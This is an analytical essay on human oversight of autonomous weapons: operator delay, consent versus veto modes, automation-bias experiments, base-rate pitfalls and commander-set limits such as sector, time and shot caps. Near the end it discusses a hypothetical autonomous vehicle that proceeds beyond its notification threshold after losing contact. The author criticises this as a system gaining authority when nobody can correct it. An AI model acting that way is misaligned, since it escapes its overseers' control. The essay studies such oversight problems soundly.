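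Even this assumes the four decisions are separate, which they may not be. A ship can also defend itself with decoys, which lure missiles away by imitating a target. *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2018) describes how a decoy that works against one missile can pull a second missile away from its own decoy and into the ship. The operator then has to consider the whole raid at once. Adding operators would shorten the queue, but they would have to coordinate in the same few seconds.

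Delay also grows much faster than workload. Saephan and Sadler use a standard model of a queue with one server, in which tasks arrive at random at an average rate λ and the operator completes them at an average rate μ. The fraction of time that the operator is busy is λ/μ, and the average time from a task's arrival to its completion is

W = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

As λ approaches μ, the denominator approaches zero and the delay rises steeply. If a decision takes 4 seconds on average, an operator who is busy half the time completes a task 8 seconds after it arrives. The delay is 20 seconds when the operator is busy 80 per cent of the time, 40 seconds at 90 per cent and 80 seconds at 95 per cent. This happens because an operator catches up during idle moments. When tasks bunch together and few idle moments remain, the backlog persists and new tasks join the end of it.

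With these numbers, the average delay exceeds the supersonic budget once the operator is busy a little over 70 per cent of the time. The model probably underestimates the delay in a coordinated raid, because it assumes a steady flow of threats over a long period, whereas in a raid they arrive close together.

Besides queueing, people perform worse when they are very busy or have very little to do. Saephan and Sadler cite earlier research in which the performance of people operating multiple drones fell when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time or less than 40 per cent. A missile-defence operator may spend weeks well below 40 per cent and then exceed 70 per cent within seconds.

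Handing over more of the work to software helps less than one might hope. Cummings and Mitchell ran a simulation in which one person supervised four highly autonomous drones on a mission to destroy air defences, to find out how many such drones one person could handle. An older formula divides the time a drone can be left alone by the time it takes to deal with it, and adds one. If a drone can be left alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the limit is seven drones. Cummings and Mitchell added the time the drone waits for the operator to the 10 seconds, so a 20-second wait lowers the limit to three.

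When they included the waiting times from their simulation, the predicted number of drones fell by up to 67 per cent, mostly because operators had lost track of the situation. They also tested "management by exception", which works much like veto mode. This should have removed most of the queueing, but the prediction still fell by 36 per cent because operators were slow to notice that something needed them. These percentages come from a simulated drone mission and wouldn't carry over to a ship. The same problem would probably occur there, though, because an operator with a veto doesn't have to approve each shot but still has to spot the one that is wrong.

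### Consent, veto and abort

A person can approve an engagement, forbid it before launch, or abort it once the interceptor is in the air.

| | What the person needs | What happens if they are late | Who bears the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | A working link or console, a control that releases the weapon, and time to judge before the last moment to fire | The weapon doesn't fire | Whoever the weapon was protecting |
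| Veto | The same, with a control that stops the weapon, and a delay before it fires | The weapon fires | Whoever is in or near a wrongly chosen target |
| Abort in flight | A link to the interceptor itself, an interceptor that can turn away or destroy itself, and enough flight time left | The interceptor carries on | The same people as with a veto |

The time budget is the longest that the operator's chance to veto could last. If the software fires as soon as it has a track, the operator has no veto in practice, however long the budget is. Someone has to make the weapon wait, which is risky because the supersonic missile comes 850 metres closer every second, and a ship that holds its first shot until the last moment has no time for a second one if the first misses.

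In the example, the option to abort in flight gives the operator up to seven more seconds, minus the response times of the operator and the link. Some weapons for use against buildings carry a camera, and Technology and Society notes that this gives the pilot a short time to redirect the weapon if the target turns out to be wrong. A burst from a gun cannot be redirected. An enemy may also jam the link. Designers could make an interceptor destroy itself whenever it loses contact, but then jamming would disable the defence.

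The 1987 attack on the USS Stark, an American frigate, showed the danger of delay when a weapon needs people to act before it can fire. According to the account on Station HYPO, a naval history website, an Iraqi aircraft fired an Exocet missile from 22.5 nautical miles, about two minutes' flight away. The crew had more time than the subsonic budget in the example and used almost none of it. The lookout saw the launch but took it for a distant object on the surface. A minute before impact, an officer had the Phalanx gun placed on standby. The lookout then reported an incoming missile, but nobody told that officer, and the missile hit seconds later.

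The Stark's crew were harmed by their own delay, but a delay can also harm people on other ships. In the Red Sea, the Houthis aimed the overwhelming majority of their weapons at merchant ships, according to the US admiral whom Rev quotes. If the crew of a destroyer in consent mode hesitates there, civilian sailors may die.

In veto mode, delay endangers people whom the machine has mistaken for a threat, and they had no say in the choice of mode. A captain who chooses between the modes is personally at risk from late consent but not from a late veto. Veto mode can still be the right choice against a fast missile, and US policy makes an exception for defence against time-critical attacks. But the captain's one-sided risk is a reason for somebody else to set the conditions for using veto mode.

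### Is a veto of a few seconds any control at all?

Many writers think that a person without enough time to decide does not have meaningful control. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) hold that the person needs enough time both to understand the context and to make the decision. A design that hands over a decision without that time gives the person an impossible task. They compare it to a self-driving car that suddenly returns control to its driver in difficult traffic.

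The United States has accepted part of this argument. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes the US delegation to the CCW talks as saying that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little judgement, if any. That operator must still act before the weapon fires, whereas one with a three-second veto may do nothing at all. Time pressure also makes automation bias more likely, so the operator may not use the three seconds to doubt the machine.

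A veto that comes too late to stop the first mistake may still prevent later ones. Suppose a software fault makes a system fire at a friendly aircraft every thirty seconds, and the operator needs twenty seconds to realise what is happening and switch the system off. The first aircraft is lost, but the operator saves all the others.

This is a real benefit, and a good reason to keep a stop button on every such weapon, but it depends on three conditions. The mistakes have to come one after another, because if the system fires at four friendly aircraft at once, the operator can't save any of them. The operator has to recognise the first mistake, but the display may show only that a hostile missile was destroyed. Switching the system off also has to be safe, which it isn't during a genuine raid. The ICRC says that an override can help to avert harm, "but not always", and notes that air defences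 have shot down friendly aircraft before anyone could deactivate them.

Because of such limits, the ICRC also recommends automatic fail-safes, which shut a system down when it malfunctions or meets an unfamiliar environment. According to Firlej and Taeihagh, US policy has a similar default, under which a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its operators intended should request further human input or break off. These measures catch only problems that the machine can detect, so they would not stop a system that misidentifies an aircraft as a missile with high confidence.

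A few seconds give the overseer some control over a series of engagements but very little over any single one. A short veto window may help meet the requirement that a human control "the attack" if that means a whole raid, but it contributes almost nothing if it means one missile.

### Deadlines that commanders choose

In the worked example, the speed of the incoming missile sets the deadline. Many other deadlines in war come from the attacker's own plans. One way to tell them apart is by what happens if nobody fires. In the worked example the ship is hit, but in Trabucco's example of a drone strike on a vehicle nearing a residential area, the operators only lose an opportunity. Consent mode has little downside for them there, and it is hard to see why silence should count as permission.

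Van Diggelen and colleagues give three reasons why armed forces want machines that act without direct human operation: radio links may fail, the tempo may be too high, and there may be too many machines for the available operators. The tempo is a physical constraint in defence against hypersonic missiles, whose speed limits the time to decide. The shortage of operators is largely a result of staffing decisions. An armed force that gives one person a hundred drones creates a queue of decisions like the one a coordinated enemy raid creates, and could shorten it by sending fewer drones or assigning more people.

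Commanders may argue that the enemy sets their pace too. Ousborne describes truck-mounted launchers whose crews "shoot and scoot", so a commander who hesitates may let a launcher escape and fire again. That risk is serious, but the commander usually has minutes rather than seconds to decide, and the ship still has a chance to intercept the next missile. The risk is a stronger reason to have a person decide quickly than to remove the person from the decision.

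People sometimes act as if they had a deadline when they could have waited. In 1994, two American F-15 fighters patrolling northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters after mistaking them for Iraqi ones, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots could probably have stayed out of range and kept checking, because a helicopter cannot close on a fighter the way a missile closes on a ship. Technology and Society nevertheless treats this as a typical decision under time pressure, in which a moving target that looks like a threat leaves little time for good judgement.

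More time does not guarantee a correct decision either. Planners usually prepare attacks on fixed targets days or weeks ahead, with analysts to study the target and lawyers to advise on it. NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia had such a process, and an American aircraft still bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse. The maps were faulty, and the reviewers missed the error even though they did not have to decide within seconds.

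## How operators judge what the machine tells them

The operator overseeing a ship's missile defence almost always sees an incoming missile only as a symbol on a screen, with some numbers and a label that software has worked out from radar echoes and radio signals. If the label is wrong, the operator usually has to discover the error from the same screen in the seconds available. A veto is therefore only as good as the operator's judgement of the machine's output. Researchers have tested that judgement in students, the general public and, more recently, soldiers, with mixed results.

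### What reaches the screen

Suppose an aircraft is approaching the ship. The display can give the operator four kinds of information about it:

- sensor data, such as its position, speed, height and reply to the "identification friend or foe" query;
- a classification, such as "hostile";
- a confidence figure, such as 95 per cent;
- a recommendation, such as to engage it with a particular missile.

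A classification is quicker to read than the data behind it, but it leaves a lot out. An operator can see from the data that an aircraft is climbing, which is odd for one attacking a ship. The word "hostile" doesn't show whether the software took the climb into account, or how close it came to a different label. A recommendation to fire can also hide that there was time to wait.

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain show what operators lose to automation, using a diagram that traces a decision from the first alert, through gathering data and weighing options, to carrying out the choice. A person who works through these steps learns something at each one. Automation gives them a shortcut because the computer does the steps, but they reach the decision without that knowledge and their situation awareness suffers. Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop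 problem, and it can affect even an operator who is officially in or on the loop.

The interface can improve or worsen operators' judgment of what the machine tells them. A remote operator's only sensory connection with the weapon is through the interface (Puscas, 2022, *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Its design matters even when operators are well trained. CSET compared the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and concluded that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among pilots, and that each philosophy carries its own risks.

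Designers must decide whether to show the operator the situation or recommend an action. Cummings and Guerlain describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who received accurate advice from a computer did better than pilots without it, but those who received wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder therefore recommended displaying only the status of the aircraft unless the advice was perfectly reliable. On a ship, however, a status display takes longer to interpret, and the overseer has 13 seconds to respond to the supersonic missile in the earlier example.

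### What "99 per cent accurate" means

Even a truthful figure for the machine's accuracy can mislead. Suppose that 1 track in 1,000 is hostile. A classifier correctly labels 99 per cent of the hostile tracks, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly labels 1 per cent of the others as hostile, which is its false-alarm rate. These are invented numbers, but they are easy to follow through 100,000 tracks:

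| | Labelled "hostile" | Labelled "not hostile" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really hostile | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Not hostile | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

The classifier gets 99,000 of the 100,000 tracks right, so its manufacturer can honestly call it 99 per cent accurate. But only 99 of the 1,098 "hostile" labels are correct, or about 9 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

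P(hostile, given the label) = (0.001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

An operator who knows only the phrase "99 per cent accurate" will probably take a hostile label to be 99 per cent certain, confusing how often hostile tracks get the label with how often the label is right. If one track in a thousand is hostile, an operator in veto mode who trusted every label would let the weapon fire at about ten harmless tracks for each hostile one. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when threats are this rare, because a program that labelled every track "not hostile" would be 99.9 per cent accurate and never detect a missile.

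The same classifier deserves much more trust when more of the tracks are hostile:

| Share of tracks that are hostile | How often a "hostile" label is right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% |

So an operator should doubt a "hostile" label in a quiet week and mostly believe it in the middle of a raid. The reliability of a confidence figure on the screen also depends on how common hostile tracks are. If engineers set up the software with test data in which half the tracks were hostile, it could display "99 per cent" for evidence that, in quiet waters, makes a track only 9 per cent likely to be hostile. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the operator or the system is right, so a system that is well calibrated in the laboratory can be badly calibrated at sea.

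A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the classifier's. If a second source is just as accurate as the classifier and both indicate that a track is hostile, the probability that it is hostile rises from 9 per cent to about 91 per cent. Looking again at the radar data that misled the classifier helps much less, because the same data may mislead the operator too.

An operator who spends months seeing ten false alarms for every real threat will learn to dismiss alarms, which could be fatal in a real attack.

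### Experiments with bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine does not report. The usual military example is the Patriot missile system, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting output that should be trusted, as when the crew of the USS Vincennes disregarded correct information from the ship's Aegis combat system before shooting down an airliner in 1988.

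Sharkey's objection to consent mode relies partly on an experiment about redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight, which Cummings published in 2004. Cummings and Guerlain describe in full what appears to be the same experiment. The US Navy foresaw launching up to 128 missiles in a single strike and wanted operators to be able to redirect one to a target that had just appeared. Sixty-four engineering students trained for about an hour and a half, then picked a missile from a printed table, once with the computer's ranking of three candidates and once without. Half of the students were briefed on intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account, which made its recommendation wrong.

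The ranking made the students faster, whether it was right or wrong. It made no significant difference to their accuracy overall, but they were significantly less accurate when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). The students were choosing from a ranked list, so the result is more relevant to Sharkey's level 2 than to consent mode, and it supports his worry that people will take the top entry. In response, Cummings and Guerlain changed their next prototype so that software would eliminate the missiles that could not do the job, and the operator would choose among the rest without a recommendation.

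For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each participant decided ten times, within 7 or 10 seconds, whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then suggested an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could change their own.

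In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time after receiving advice. The advice was random, so it contradicted them about half the time. If hardly anyone abandoned an answer that the adviser had just confirmed, people gave way in nearly half of all disagreements. The estimated chance of switching on an algorithm's advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with rather more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding.

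But switching is not always a mistake. In the practice rounds, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. The survey is good evidence that people defer readily when unsure, but weaker evidence about how much harm deferring does when they know what they are doing.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, measured the effect of unreliable advice more directly. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had. A robot gave an opinion chosen at random, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire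 a missile.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, with a robot in the room or on a screen | 423, online |
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, participants' accuracy fell from about two-thirds to worse than chance, even though the robot had introduced itself as fallible and the experimenters had reminded everybody that mistakes could kill children. Time pressure can't explain the result, because participants could take as long as they liked. A humanlike robot had only slightly more influence than a plain machine that displayed text.

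When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although the agreement was random too. This added confidence may matter as much as the reversals. An operator who already suspects that a track is hostile may take the software's "hostile" label as independent confirmation even when the label adds no information.

Participants never learned whether they had been right, so they had no good way of discovering that the robot was useless. Holbrook and colleagues also stress that the task does not resemble real military identification. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Deferring to the robot would have been sensible if those ratings had been correct. Their mistake was to rate it so highly with no evidence of how well it performed.

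### What changes when the participants are soldiers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the aircraft test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3 per cent of cases and the comparison group in 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

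The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing, which is roughly how people with calibrated confidence should respond. The public hardly distinguished between the two.

As Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison can't prove that military training explains the difference between the cadets and the public. The public took the test in 2022, when people had less experience of AI tools, and the cadets were much better at the task to begin with, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the public's 52 per cent.

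Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of trials in both groups, which would make it far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high. Only about half of the advice was correct, so a rate of 45 per cent would mean that people rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. More likely, it includes many cases in which participants had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

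Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real AI system that recommends targets. They ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

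This seriously challenges the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer recommends without scrutiny. But it compares trust in a machine with trust in an officer, and a person can trust the machine less and still trust it too much. The situation also differs from missile defence, because refusing to approve a strike is usually the cautious choice, while ignoring a correct warning on a ship under attack is not.

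Some of what looks like automation bias may be deference to advice of any kind. The West Point cadets switched about as often for a human analyst as for an AI. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then decided how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. About half changed their answer after advice to minimise total deaths (20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human). When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The dilemma had no correct answer, so this was not bias in the strict sense, but it suggests that operators would be no more critical of a machine's recommendation if a human colleague passed it on.

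### Watching a machine that is nearly always right

In all of these experiments, participants had a question to answer. An overseer in veto mode may get no question and have to notice unprompted that the weapon is about to make a mistake. A person who fails to act because the machine raised no alarm makes what researchers call an omission error. Kahn and colleagues couldn't measure such errors because their participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

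Better machines may make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen thousands of correct labels has little reason to study the next one. The earlier calculation of a veto's value assumed that the operator catches half of the machine's mistakes, however rare they are. If that share falls as the machine improves, the veto loses value faster than the calculation showed.

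In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, yet also gave its predictions too little weight. They underweighted the predictions mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information.

Long watches make these judgments harder, because vigilance falls when nothing happens and crews get tired. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes a test in which participants looked for undersea threats, sometimes with software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve their performance at the times of day when they were alert. With the software, their detection did not decline when they were tired, but fatigue made them more confident in their false alarms. Tired operators using such software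 might therefore detect threats as well as alert ones do, but be harder to persuade that they have made a mistake.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The easiest remedy is to warn people that the AI can be wrong, but this seems to do little while the AI is giving advice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports an experiment in which participants classified images of dark and light cells. On the type of image that the AI got wrong, participants made errors 35 per cent of the time without a warning and 32 per cent with one. People working without the AI made errors 4 per cent of the time. The warning reduced errors more in a second phase, where the error rates were 24 per cent without it and 15 per cent with it.

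Showing operators the machine's uncertainty looks more promising, since the West Point cadets did respond to information about its testing. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that the best policy in their fact-checking task was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, together with the AI's prediction. That makes sense there, but for a weapon it would exclude the operator from the worst case, in which the software confidently identifies an airliner as a missile. A display could instead show how often "hostile" labels have been right under similar conditions, which would address the base-rate problem, but none of these experiments tested this.

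Evidence that explanations help operators is mixed. In *Black Box Warfare*, more detailed information removed the gap between trust in the system and trust in human officers. This is an improvement only if the system's recommendations deserved more trust, because an explanation that reassured people about bad recommendations would also close the gap. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed the research on such designs. According to Kahn and colleagues' summary, the most effective designs make people question and independently verify the output, while simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust. Puscas similarly warns that dashboards meant to reveal an AI's reasoning add complexity that can itself compromise control. An operator with 13 seconds to decide will not have time to study a dashboard, but a single relevant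 fact, such as "climbing", might be useful.

Another approach is to make the operator form a judgement before seeing the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues suggest this, citing an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which similar measures reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals. Yet in Holbrook's own experiments, and in both aircraft tests, participants committed to an answer before receiving advice, and many still changed it when the advice differed, so this step is evidently not enough. It might help more to require the crew to consult another source when the two judgements differ, rather than inviting the operator to change their mind. Consulting another source takes time, so it is far more suitable for decisions about a slow aircraft than about a supersonic missile.

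Supervisors can also insert test cases, such as a deliberately wrong label, to see whether the operator catches them. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that people check more carefully after they have seen a system fail, but this is only indirect evidence for such tests. The tests should imitate the machine's errors, for example by labelling an airliner as a missile. Adding fake missiles would teach operators that threats are more common than they are. On a live weapon in veto mode, a false track might set off a real shot, so these tests should be run in a simulator or on a system that cannot fire.

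### Whether trained crews would do better

Experience helps operators catch a machine's errors, but research on radiologists suggests that it may not help enough. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones, even though they could all examine the mammograms themselves. Even good advice may not help much. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average.

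*What is Wrong With Automation Bias* cites research by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. This is worrying for veto mode, where an overseer fails mainly by not noticing a problem.

Unlike all these people, the members of a missile crew drill together, know one system well and can contradict each other, which should help. But they may also be frightened or exhausted, and may never have seen a mislabelled airliner before. None of these experiments put a trained crew in veto mode with seconds left and one wrong label among many correct ones. A navy could run this test by mislabelling an airliner in a simulator exercise, without telling the crews, and counting how many of them stop the shot. Without such data, any estimate of how often overseers catch a weapon's mistakes is largely a guess.

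## Limits set before the weapon is switched on

If nobody knows how often an overseer would catch a mistake in the last few seconds, it makes sense to exercise some of the control earlier. A commander who has an hour before a raid can decide what the weapon may fire at, where, for how long and how many times, and what should make it shut down. The weapon then selects and engages individual targets within those limits. A captain who puts a Phalanx on automatic already does a simple version of this, and the CCW's draft text lists similar limits.

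### Three kinds of control

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, sorts the available measures into three kinds.

The first kind of control is over the weapon's parameters, such as target types, area, running time, the force of its munitions and automatic shutdown. These limits work best for targets that are military by nature, such as incoming missiles, because their status will not change while the weapon is running. A house occupied by soldiers may become a civilian object as soon as they leave.

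Control over the environment means keeping away people and objects that the weapon might hit by mistake. Armed forces declare exclusion zones for civilian ships and aircraft, or put fences and warning signs around minefields. But fences and signs did so little to protect civilians from anti-personnel mines that a 1997 treaty banned the mines.

The third kind is control through human–machine interaction, which includes supervision, the veto and the power to switch the weapon off.

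Boulanin and colleagues expect nearly every use to need all three kinds of limit, with one kind made stricter where another is weak. A crew cannot properly supervise a ship's defence against many missiles at once, so the limits on the weapon and its surroundings have to be tighter. An enemy may also jam the operator's link during an operation, so some limits have to work without the link.

They do not accept decisions made during design or general planning as a substitute for control at the point of use, because the user has to judge a specific attack. Limits that a commander sets for one night's operation could meet that requirement, but factory settings could not.

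### An authorisation for one night

Suppose a base expects attack drones that fly at about 50 metres per second. Its commander signs this authorisation for an automatic defence system (all the numbers are illustrative):

- **Purpose:** defend the base against attack drones.
- **Sector:** bearings 060° to 120°, out to 5 km from the launcher.
- **Height:** 50 to 500 metres.
- **Speed:** 40 to 60 metres per second.
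- **Time:** 01:00 to 03:00.
- **Shots:** no more than four, after which the system stops until the commander signs again.
- **Shutdown:** stop if the operator's link or a sensor fails, or if the air traffic controller reports a friendly aircraft within 15 km.

The speed band allows for wind. A headwind of 10 metres per second slows the drone to 40 metres per second over the ground, and a tailwind of the same strength speeds it up to 60.

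The commander wants to stop drones, but the software cannot apply that purpose directly, so it fires at anything that meets its criteria for position, height and speed.

At 01:40 a medical helicopter, diverted from another hospital, approaches through the sector at a height of 200 metres and a speed of 65 metres per second. From 3 km out it slows to land, losing 1 metre per second every second.

| Limit | Effect on the helicopter's safety |
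|---|---|
| Sector | None once it comes within 5 km. An approach from the west would have been safe. |
| Height | None, because 200 metres is inside the band. |
| Speed | Protects it for the first 36 seconds in the sector. It then slows to 60 metres per second and meets every condition for 20 seconds, until it drops below 40. |
| Time | None at 01:40. At 03:05 the system would have been off. |
| Shots | Does not prevent the first shot, unless the system has already fired all four. |
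| Shutdown | Protects it completely if the controller knows about the flight and reports it. The helicopter takes about two and a half minutes to get from 15 km to the edge of the sector. |

The sector, height, speed and time limits are based on what the commander expected when signing, and the helicopter happens to fall within them. Only the shutdown condition can take account of something the commander learns later, and it works only if somebody passes on the news. Narrowing the speed band to 48–52 metres per second would cut the dangerous period from 20 seconds to 4, but the system would then miss drones in a moderate wind.

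Shutting down is also risky, because the system would be off for about four minutes while the helicopter lands, and a drone can cross the sector in 100 seconds. But 100 seconds is much longer than missile defence allows, so the base could switch to consent mode while the helicopter is near. If a person can approve each shot during those four minutes, the commander needs a good reason for not requiring approval all night. The most likely reason is that more drones may come at once than the available operators can handle.

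The limit on shots is also a compromise. An enemy could use it up with four cheap decoys, leaving the base exposed until the commander signs again, but it guarantees that a person reconsiders the situation before the fifth shot. Together with the time limit, it suggests an answer to how long one attack may last, which Roff and Moyes left open. Boulanin and colleagues hold that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, because from then on it endangers anything in the area that fits the target profile. On that view, the commander has to judge the whole two hours as one attack.

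### How the risk grows with time and area

The longer the system runs and the larger its sector, the more likely it is that something harmless will meet its conditions. If such objects turn up at random at a steady rate r per square kilometre per hour, the expected number in an area A over a time t is

N = r × A × t

and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−N).

The base's sector is a sixth of a circle, so its area is πR²/6, or about 13 square kilometres at a radius of 5 km. Suppose r is 0.001, or one harmless match for every 1,000 square kilometres covered for an hour.

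| Radius of the sector | Chance of a harmless match in 2 hours | Chance in 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 2.6% | 9.9% |
| 10 km | 9.9% | 34% |

Doubling the radius quadruples the area, which adds as much risk as running the system four times as long. Doing both raises the expected number of harmless objects that match the target profile sixteenfold.

The assumption of a steady rate is probably too optimistic. A drone raid causes casualties, so medical helicopters are most likely to come when the system is most likely to be on. The commander's information also becomes less reliable over time, since a flight schedule checked at midnight predicts the next half hour better than the following morning. Boulanin and colleagues therefore want weapons that run for a long time to have narrower target profiles, smaller areas, automatic shutdown and more control over their surroundings.

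### Signing for decisions in advance

Somebody has to prepare such limits and answer for them. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an *advance control directive*, modelled on the advance care directive in which patients record which treatments they would accept if they became unable to decide. The control directive would record what a commander authorises an autonomous system to do when people are out of contact or too slow to intervene.

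The commander would prepare the mission with lawyers, engineers and experts in simulation and operations, and they would rehearse it in simulation at a speed people can follow. The simulation would slow down a fast system, such as an automatic defence against cyberattacks, so that they can examine each step, and speed up a long undersea patrol so that they do not lose concentration.

Devitt lists nine items for the directive, including a description of the system, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions it may carry out, the legal rules, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. The directive also separates functions the manufacturer designed from behaviour the commander authorised, so that people know who is responsible for each. The remaining items are safety procedures, the recovery of damaged equipment, and the records to keep.

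The commander who signs the directive needs detailed knowledge of the system. Devitt suggests that a higher commander should also understand the directive and accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment. During the mission, the system compares its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive. It records its actions and sends the record to the commander once communication resumes.

It is less clear when the authority ends. Devitt writes that a directive covers a specified period, but the nine items include neither an expiry time nor a rule for a weapon still in flight when the period ends. For the base's drone defence, the limits at 03:00 and the fourth shot are among the most important lines in the document.

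The medical precedent is also discouraging. Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and nobody can discuss every possibility beforehand. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it will not depart from what they authorised. This makes the machine more predictable, but it removes a safeguard that patients have. A doctor may notice that a directive doesn't fit the case, whereas the drone defence would follow its instructions exactly and fire at the helicopter. Patients also accept risks mainly for themselves, whereas the drone defence endangers a crew who never agreed to the risk.

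One medical principle that does carry over well is that a directive loses validity if the patient signed it on misleading or incomplete information. Devitt applies the same test to commanders. If the air staff knew about a planned medical flight and did not mention it, the commander's signed approval is much less valid.

### Replacing control with command

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) takes its title phrase from Devitt but favours giving machines more freedom. It argues that "meaningful human control" is the wrong requirement for autonomous systems because constant supervision takes away the advantage of speed and depends on a radio link that an enemy can attack.

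Their alternative comes from *mission command*, a doctrine in which commanders explain what they want to achieve and why, and leave subordinates to work out how. A human commander would set the aim, the acceptable risk and the events the machine must report. The machine would choose its own actions within those bounds, and might divide the mission and delegate parts to other machines. Devitt's directive, by contrast, authorises particular actions in scenarios people have already examined.

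Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary unarmed vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander picks one of three routes and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. It slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 per cent, and reports this. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only acceptable detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message to the commander fails to get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour partway through, and the soldier reaches hospital. Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working as it should.

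An ambulance should probably carry on, because waiting by the tree could kill the patient and a detour does little harm. But the vehicle gained authority when it lost contact, just when nobody could correct it. A weapon that followed the same rule would treat lost contact as permission, like the drone in Trabucco's example. The base's authorisation instead ends when the link fails. Approval afterwards also means much less for a weapon, because a commander can call back a vehicle on a detour but cannot undo a shot. Hepworth and colleagues intend their model for autonomous weapons too, but their example covers only a case where carrying on is the safer choice.

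### Control without anyone watching

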